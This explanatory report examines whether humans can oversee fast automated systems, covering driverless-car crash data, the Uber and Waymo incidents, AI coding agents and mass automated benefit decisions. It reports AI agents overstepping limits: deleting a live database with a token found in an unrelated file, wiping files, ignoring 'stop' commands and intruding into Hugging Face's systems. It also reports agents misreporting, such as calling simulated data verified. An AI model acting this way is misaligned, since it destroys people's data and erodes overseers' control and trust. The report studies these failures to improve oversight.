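Drivers may leave less room behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which drivers followed automated cars more closely. In one experiment, only drivers who trusted the technology did so. Other researchers suspect the pattern comes partly from how automated cars collect the data. If the pattern is real, drivers are leaving themselves less room to react when an automated car that usually drives smoothly brakes hard.

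### What the crash reports show

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared these reports with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. (ADS stands for automated driving systems.) The reports cover 2,450 incidents up to August 2026, including 828 from 2021–2024, the years for which data on human drivers exist. A language model sorted the companies' written accounts by type of crash.

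Most companies do not publish their mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes per mile. Companies must also report contacts so slight that most people would not call the police, so Jang filtered the reports in several ways, for example by injury or airbag deployment, and claimed a difference only if it appeared under every filter. Two differences met this standard. Among automated vehicles' crashes, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share.

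For every 100 times that another vehicle ran into the back of an automated car, an automated car ran into the back of another vehicle about 12 times (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 23). Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang calculated this from the companies' coded entries for where each vehicle was damaged, because the language model was unreliable. In 26 crashes where those entries indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model's classification matched them only seven times, apparently because it was based on the company's account of events.

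Jang's method cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often than people. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) addressed that question for Waymo, which does publish its mileage. The three researchers, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes judged reportable in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The study compared them with human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding freeways.

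| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate per mile, where human drivers = 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo car hits the car ahead* | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hits the Waymo car from behind* | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
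| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

*Crashes between two vehicles only.

These large differences agree in direction with Jang's two findings about the mix. The cyclist figure rests on three crashes, too few to tell whether Waymo does better or worse than people. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so its cars probably spent more time on slow streets. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

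Raw crash counts can give a very different impression from crash rates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but Waymo also operates far more driverless cars than anyone else. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

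Before these studies, the best-known comparison was by Abdel-Aty and Ding in 2024. According to Jang's summary, they compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving ordinary ones, matched on conditions. Accidents were less likely for the first group in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely in turns. The result for turns seems to contradict the scarcity of turn-across-path crashes in Jang's data. But the 2024 study estimated odds within matched situations, covered every kind of turn, and included driver-assistance systems, which leave a person responsible for the driving. The study is therefore a poor guide to how driverless taxis behave now.

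### Why other cars hit them from behind

The imbalance in rear-end crashes has three common explanations. Automated cars may brake in ways that surprise people, the drivers behind may be following too closely, or the reporting rules may cover minor bumps that human drivers never report.

Strict reporting greatly inflates the number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged 209 of 262 rear-end incidents, about 80 per cent, too minor for a reasonable person to report. The imbalance remains without those incidents, as other cars hit Waymo's from behind 13 times and Waymo's hit the car ahead twice. Jang's ratio also changed little with the filter, staying between 0.08 and 0.15.

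Most of the imbalance arises because Waymo cars rarely hit the car in front. Their rate for those crashes is 0.09 of the human rate, and their rate of being hit from behind is 0.60 of it. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.15, close to Jang's ratio of 0.12. If abrupt braking were causing many extra crashes, Waymo cars should be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. They are hit less often, although the confidence interval for the 0.60 figure extends just above 1. Abrupt braking may still cause some crashes, since a car that braked more predictably on the same streets might be hit even less often.

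Traffic law usually blames the driver behind for a rear-end crash, and the crash accounts mostly support that. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues found that the automated car hit the vehicle in front in about 6 per cent of rear-end crashes serious enough to report, and was probably the main contributor in 13 per cent. They therefore held the automated car responsible in a few crashes where it was hit from behind. The companies wrote the accounts and may have left out some of their cars' mistakes.

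Other evidence bears more directly on the cars' behaviour. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) cites Lee and colleagues, who analysed 260 Californian crash reports and found automated vehicles more prone to rear-end collisions in automated mode than with a person driving. This comparison avoids differences between makes of car, but crash reports alone can't show whether cars in automated mode had more rear-end crashes or fewer crashes of other kinds.

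Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking by checking how often the automated car was stationary when the crash happened. It was stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars, and Jang saw no evidence in this that braking style had distorted the result. But a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the next one hits it, so abrupt braking could also produce the lower figure. Settling this would require data on how hard each car braked in the last few seconds before the crash, which the public reports don't give.

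Stricter reporting therefore accounts for many of the reported rear-end crashes but little of the imbalance. For Waymo, the imbalance exists mostly because its cars seldom hit others. Surprising stops probably cause some of the remaining crashes, especially when the driver behind is following closely, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

### Hesitation at junctions

A following driver has only one car to watch, but at a junction where every road has a stop sign, drivers have to work out who goes first, largely by watching one another's speed. Rahmani and colleagues analysed about 2,600 encounters at such junctions, recorded by Waymo's and Lyft's automated cars, to find out what happened to the vehicle that went through second.

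The researchers calculated how hard each of these vehicles would have had to brake to stop before the point where the two paths met. At speed v and distance d, this is v²/2d, so a car moving at 5 metres per second with 15 metres left would need to brake at about 0.8 metres per second squared. They recorded the highest value during each approach. When a human driver went second, the average of these highest values was greater if the first vehicle was automated. In the Waymo data, it rose from 0.53 to 0.69 where paths crossed and from 0.58 to 0.89 where they merged. In the Lyft data, it rose from 0.61 to 0.88 where paths crossed and from 0.59 to 0.85 where they merged.

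Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people slowed down late because they were unsure whether the automated car was yielding or going. That is plausible, but the researchers calculated the required braking from speeds and distances and did not measure how hard anyone braked. The required braking was also mild, well under a third of the firm braking needed in the earlier motorway example. The same numbers could come from drivers who expected an automated car to be cautious and approached it faster. Human drivers also behaved more consistently towards automated cars than towards one another, which is some evidence of greater predictability.

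Jang's crash data show the extreme form of this caution. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the automated car was stationary at impact 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for human-driven cars in the same position. For sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the figures were 65 and 6 per cent. Some of these cars may have stopped where nobody expected it. Others may have responded well, detecting the danger and stopping before the other driver hit them.

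### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with automated driving software and a safety operator at the wheel. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. (Lidar, in the table below, measures distance with laser pulses.)

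| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
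| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, which switches the automation off |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

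Uber had added the one-second delay because the software often detected dangers that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them would have been hazardous. The delay gave the system time to check and the operator time to take over. It was meant to prevent sudden, unexplained stops that surprise following drivers, but it also delayed braking when the danger was real.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 69 kilometres per hour and was about 22 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop, so even immediate full braking would not have stopped it in time. Full braking would still have cut the impact speed from about 63 kilometres per hour to below 30 and given Herzberg about another half-second to keep walking. But even after the delay, the software was designed to slow the car gradually and sound the alarm if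 maximum braking could not prevent a collision.

Had she been watching the road, the operator would have had much more time to react than the system left her. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled 29 metres in that time and another 26 while stopping. To stop in time, the operator would have had to notice the danger about 2.9 seconds before impact, or 2.7 seconds after the radar first detected Herzberg. But she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it, too late for even an alert driver to do much more than begin to brake. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for failing to guard against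 operators' inattention.

Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, which the board counted as a contributing factor. But a pedestrian could not have known from the approaching car that its software had not recognised her. A car moving at a steady speed with its headlights on looks the same whether the driver has seen someone and still has time to slow, or has seen no one.

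### What fast reactions prevent

The same investigation contains some of the strongest evidence for quick machine reactions. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's engineers disabled while their software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, but the results were far better than the real outcome.

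A more recent crash suggests how much a fraction of a second can matter. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the safety board opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car braked from about 27 kilometres per hour to less than 10 before contact. According to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 22 or 23 kilometres per hour. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have started braking about a quarter of a second before the human. Waymo supplied both the data and the model, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. A careful person who expected children near a school might also have been driving more slowly.

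The crash statistics are consistent with a benefit from faster decisions but do not separate it from the effects of other factors. Insurance data show a pattern similar to the 91 per cent reduction in hitting the car ahead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's rates of property-damage and injury claims were 88 and 92 per cent lower than those of human drivers. These were liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo car.

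A long following distance would prevent many of the same crashes. In the earlier example, a machine that reacted in 0.3 seconds would need a gap of only 4.2 metres to avoid hitting the car ahead, but a slow driver who kept a two-second gap would avoid it too. Rahmani and colleagues mention research in which automated cars left significantly larger gaps than people do but responded more slowly to some events. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Much of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from constant attention and generous spacing, and fast reactions may matter most when someone appears suddenly at close range.

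### The San Francisco power cut

An automated car's fast reactions don't help when it has to wait for a person to respond. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait at the junction for an answer. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

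In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless taxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

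During those eleven hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself, so at most about 64 required someone to retrieve the car. Waymo cautioned that the total also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals.

A backlog of this kind can grow quickly even if every worker is fast. Suppose 20 workers each answer one request a minute. At 20 requests a minute they keep up. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute, and after half an hour a newly stopped car waits behind 150 others for seven and a half minutes. Cars that wait at junctions also slow the traffic around them, which may delay other Waymo cars and produce still more requests. (These numbers are only illustrative, since the filing does not say how many workers were on duty.)

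Each car's choice to wait was defensible on its own, but hundreds of cars followed the same rule in the same place at the same time, so the rule had much the same effect as a shared fault. Waymo said it had adopted the rule as a precaution during early deployment, when smaller outages caused no such problem. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another. He argued that a system that treats each car as independent may have trouble clearing such a jam, because workers may have to free particular cars before others can move.

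People outside the cars could see that they had stopped but could not tell when they would move again. In messages published in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026), the mayor, Daniel Lurie, told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. At 8:24 she told him that all the locations he had reported had been clear since before seven, and apologised that nobody had let him know. A Waymo representative later acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move.

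Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as having lost power so that cars there ask for help less often. The alert should shorten the delay between a surge in requests and a suspension of service, which was about an hour in this outage. Marking an area removes some human checks at junctions where other drivers may be behaving erratically. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants regulators to require backup remote staff for such failures, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

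Later incidents show that shared software can spread an active mistake as well as a hesitation. Three Waymo cars drove into the same closed work zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, and the department said the new incidents happened despite the corrections. The company said the work-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But workers behind a line of cones count on traffic to stay out, and they have little time to get clear when a second and third car make the same error.

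Later that month, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, Waymo suspended all rides in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November because more storms were on the way. Its cars had added to traffic jams during floods the week before. The suspension meant that other road users did not have to guess what a driverless car would do at a flooded junction. Waymo could act early because the storms were forecast, whereas the power cut had come without warning.

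## Can users stop an AI agent once it starts to go wrong?

Unlike a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, someone using an AI agent can stop it. How much this helps depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. The model reads the user's request and any relevant files, then chooses a step and carries it out with a tool, such as a program that edits a file, runs a command or sends a request to another company's server. It reads the result, chooses the next step, and repeats this loop until it has an answer or a question for the user.

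The software that runs the agent can wait for the user's approval before each tool call, which puts a human in the loop. If it doesn't wait, the user can still read the steps as they appear and interrupt between them, as a human on the loop. Interrupting in the middle of a step is less reliable. A command running on the user's own computer will usually stop, but a request that has reached someone else's server will go ahead even if the agent stops, and the user can then only try to undo the damage.

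### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

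PocketOS was using a coding tool called Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token for managing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the live database and every backup that Crane could see. Railway's server did not ask for confirmation, and Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

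Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect cars.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on this explanation. A model asked to explain a past action produces plausible text that may not describe what led to the action. Railway published the same command, so the request itself is not in doubt.

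Four days after the deletion, Railway gave its version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He wrote that the company's website delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but requests sent directly to its servers took effect at once. The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. He added that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen.

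News reports differ on whether the agent was working on live systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that PocketOS was using the agent on live systems instead of in a test environment, whereas Crane wrote that the task was in staging. Both are partly right, because the task concerned the test system but the token let the agent reach the live one.

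The evidence suggests that PocketOS recovered all its data after two or three days. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced a message from Crane, dated 27 April, confirming the recovery, and described the data as restored "apparently in full". Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, which matches Crane's first post, written before the data was restored.

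The data remained recoverable, so the time to harm for the database was much longer than nine seconds. The rental companies were harmed in less than a day because they needed their records on Saturday morning.

### Would a slower agent have helped?

The speed of the deletion itself made little difference. If the request had taken nine minutes instead of nine seconds, Crane would still have needed to know about it and have a way to cancel it. Railway's servers offered no way to cancel at the time, but they do now because Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to requests of this kind.

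Someone following the agent's steps would have had one earlier chance to intervene. The agent had to find a token before it could send the request, and searching unrelated files for passwords is a clear warning sign. Crane does not say how long the search took. A slower agent would have given an attentive user more time to intervene, but would not have helped a user who was working on something else.

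A person with the same token could have sent the same request, and Railway would have carried it out just as quickly. Abdelwahab argues that a person is less likely to do so, because people know the difference between a live system and a test system and usually stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake. That is plausible for an experienced engineer, but it concerns judgement rather than speed. Speed may have mattered indirectly, because a person stuck on a login problem might have mentioned it to a colleague before trying anything drastic, while an agent can go from the problem to a bad remedy before anyone knows about it.

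### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

An incident reported in September 2026 left more time to interrupt. The only evidence is a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, so it remains an allegation. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes the post in detail. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock options, working on copies and leaving the original files alone. Ten of the repairs went well.

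The last one involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the developer's working files. The agent's clean-up followed the junctions and deleted the files in those folders. It removed about 55,550 files in total. About 7,300 were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored file contents and history in Git, which developers use to keep earlier versions of their work. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that this took 103 seconds.

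That is an average of about 540 files a second. If the deletion ran at a steady rate and live files were spread evenly among the rest, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000 live files, and stopping it after ten seconds would have saved more than 43,000. These figures are rough because the order of deletion is unknown, and losing the Git history early would have made every other loss harder to repair.

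Noticing the error would have been harder than stopping it. The developer expected the agent to delete thousands of files, so seeing files disappear would not have been alarming at first. At the average rate, the 7,300 intended deletions would have taken about 14 seconds. A much longer clean-up should have looked suspicious, but only to someone who knew roughly how many files the test copy held. The agent would also have had difficulty noticing, since it normally reads a command's result only after the command has finished. It then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

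In another case, a developer did stop a deletion while it was running, but too late to save a week's work. In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clear out temporary files left by other agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, including Guillemot's home directory, which held his files. The script passed, but the agent's clean-up after the test reused a variable that still contained the location of the home directory, and began deleting 700 gigabytes of data. Guillemot later reconstructed most of the data from other records.

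Undo features protect users less than they may expect. Claude Code can reverse changes it makes with its own editing tools, but not deletions made by commands it runs on the computer, according to product documentation cited in *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi. In both of these cases, a command caused the damage.

### When an agent ignores "stop"

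Guillemot could at least end the process, which takes away the model's ability to call tools. Users who instead type an instruction to stop are relying on the model to obey it, because the message is only more text for the model to read.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, let an assistant called OpenClaw manage her email. It had worked well on a test account, but on her main account it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop, according to 24tv.ua's Russian-language report *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Crane lists a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted there was a critical bug in the mode meant to prevent this.

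These are individual reports, and nobody knows how often agents fail to follow such instructions. Both users had noticed the problem and knew what they wanted to happen, but they lacked a control that worked even when the model didn't follow instructions.

### How long errors last

A deletion does its harm in one step, but many agents fail more slowly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. It traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. In the 88 runs from the larger of the paper's two collections, this error occurred a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. The visible symptom, usually a wrong final answer, appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one run 126 steps later.

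In one example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds, so those 81 turns lasted roughly 18 minutes.

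At that pace, a person has a little over a minute to catch an error that lasts 5.5 steps, which is long compared with drivers' takeover times. But the user has to recognise the error from the record of the agent's work before the wrong answer arrives. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record already contained something that contradicted the error, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent responsible for checking the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

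Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. A user who stops an agent and tells it to try again may therefore only see the same failure repeated. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were flawed, and the agents would have followed them again.

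The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch their own mistakes in time. Claude, an AI model, read the records and identified the errors. As a check, Wang and colleagues compared its choices with the steps that human reviewers had marked as decisive in the same 88 runs. The two were at most one step apart in 59 per cent of cases, and when they differed, the human reviewers usually chose the later step. Wang and colleagues also cite another study, of 1,794 runs by coding agents, which likewise found that the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

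### When nobody knows there is anything to stop

An operator can also take days to learn that its agents are involved in something harmful. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the activity ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

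METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the agents sent these at an even rate over three full days, they sent one about every four seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost 15 forty-hour weeks to review them all.

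Each of these exchanges took an agent seconds at most, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until a week after the activity had ended, too late to interrupt it. Slower agents might have done less in those three days, but OpenAI would still not have responded until someone made that connection.

### Do users watch less as agents improve?

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed data from its agent, Claude Code, and from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, it measured the length of turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October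 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic measured turns in time rather than steps, but at the pace of the agent in the simulated company, 45 seconds is about three steps and 45 minutes is about 200.

Users must approve each action Claude Code takes unless they change the setting. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

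The higher interruption rate may reflect vigilance, but it is weak evidence of it. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by rejecting it, while a user who has switched off approvals has to interrupt the agent. People also interrupt for many reasons. The most common, accounting for 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

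It can also be sensible to intervene less as agents improve. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. But an agent stops to ask only when something in its work gives it reason to doubt. At PocketOS, the agent did not ask whether the volume belonged to the live system.

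In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose their skills when a machine does the work, and the paper applies this to software. Users are also trying to get a job done while they check the agent's plans, tool calls and results, which appear faster than anyone can review them. Some of this material is misleading, because agents' reports can hide failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

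The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment, and some of the research behind it concerns chatbots or essay writing. It makes a strong case that supervising agents is difficult. The claim that long use makes an individual user worse at supervising them still needs testing over time, ideally by planting errors in an agent's work and recording how many the user catches after a week and after a year.

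### Approval prompts

One safeguard is for the agent to ask before it acts. For a single irreversible request, this is the only supervision that can work, because the user has no later chance to interrupt. Experienced users who switch from approving actions to monitoring them therefore lose their protection against this kind of error, even if they monitor carefully.

Users' behaviour suggests that they do not tolerate constant prompts for long. The rise in unsupervised sessions from 20 to over 40 per cent partly reflects users turning the prompts off, although Anthropic notes that some may be adjusting the product to their preferences. Those who keep the prompts may stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue and cite several reports of it, but do not say how often tired users approve something harmful. Exposure is heavy, since people use Claude Code for an average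 of 20 hours a week, according to a later analysis by Anthropic.

Probably only a small proportion of approval prompts matter. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by businesses' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved every call would see about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one, and most of the irreversible ones would be harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer. Mackworth's observers grew worse at spotting occasional signals even though watching for them was their only task. Approval prompts differ in that each one requires a response, but a person can respond without reading the prompt.

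Anthropic also found that human involvement was less common in more complex work, with some form of it in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see every check its customers had in place.

Even a careful reader may not learn enough from an approval prompt. The PocketOS request contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identification code, but nothing to show that the volume held live data. If the agent had added a description, it might well have called it a staging volume, because it apparently assumed so. Crane does not say whether Cursor was asking for approvals at the time. In the alleged deletion of 48,000 files, one approval could have covered the whole clean-up. To know to refuse it,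 the developer would have had to notice that the code followed junctions into other folders.

Confirmation prompts are more promising when they are rare and specific. Of the 98 actions in the simulated company, only the renamed account and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. At five seconds per action, a person would have needed about eight minutes of the 22-minute run to read all 98, but only about ten seconds to check those two. Almost anyone would have questioned the request to rename an account "Alex Turner". Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as one sent to the owner by text message. That would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion if the message had named the live database. It would have helped the developer with the junctions less, because he or she had asked for a clean-up and would have expected to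 approve one.

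## Does a human check work when decisions come by the thousand?

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions without reading them is usually checking only one agent. Insurers and government agencies, however, use automated systems to decide claims and debts by the thousand, sometimes with a person signing off the results. The difficulty there comes from throughput, the number of decisions a system makes in a given time. Each decision is less urgent than taking control of a self-driving car on a motorway, because a disputed debt can wait a week while someone reads the file.

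### How long each case gets

If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 8,333 hours a day, or about 1,042 eight-hour shifts. An organisation that automates a task to save money is unlikely to hire a thousand people to check every decision.

If the number of reviewers is fixed, the time for each case shrinks as decisions multiply. With S reviewers on eight-hour shifts and N decisions a day, each decision gets 480S/N minutes. For 50 reviewers who never take a break, this gives:

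| Decisions a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 4,800 | 5 minutes |
| 24,000 | 1 minute |
| 100,000 | 14 seconds |
| 1,200,000 | 1.2 seconds |

If the same 50 people spent five minutes on each case, they would finish 4,800 of the 100,000 and add 95,200 to the backlog every day, so managers have a strong reason to let the checks get shorter. A reviewer still signs off every case, so the records may look much the same as when the checks were thorough. The 20 seconds that some reports give for approving a military target is near the bottom of this table.

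### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims. It ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of them. The computer had started the other 22,589 and then referred them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings. The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review, in which 20,965 of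 22,427 findings proved wrong (Michigan Building Trades, 2017).

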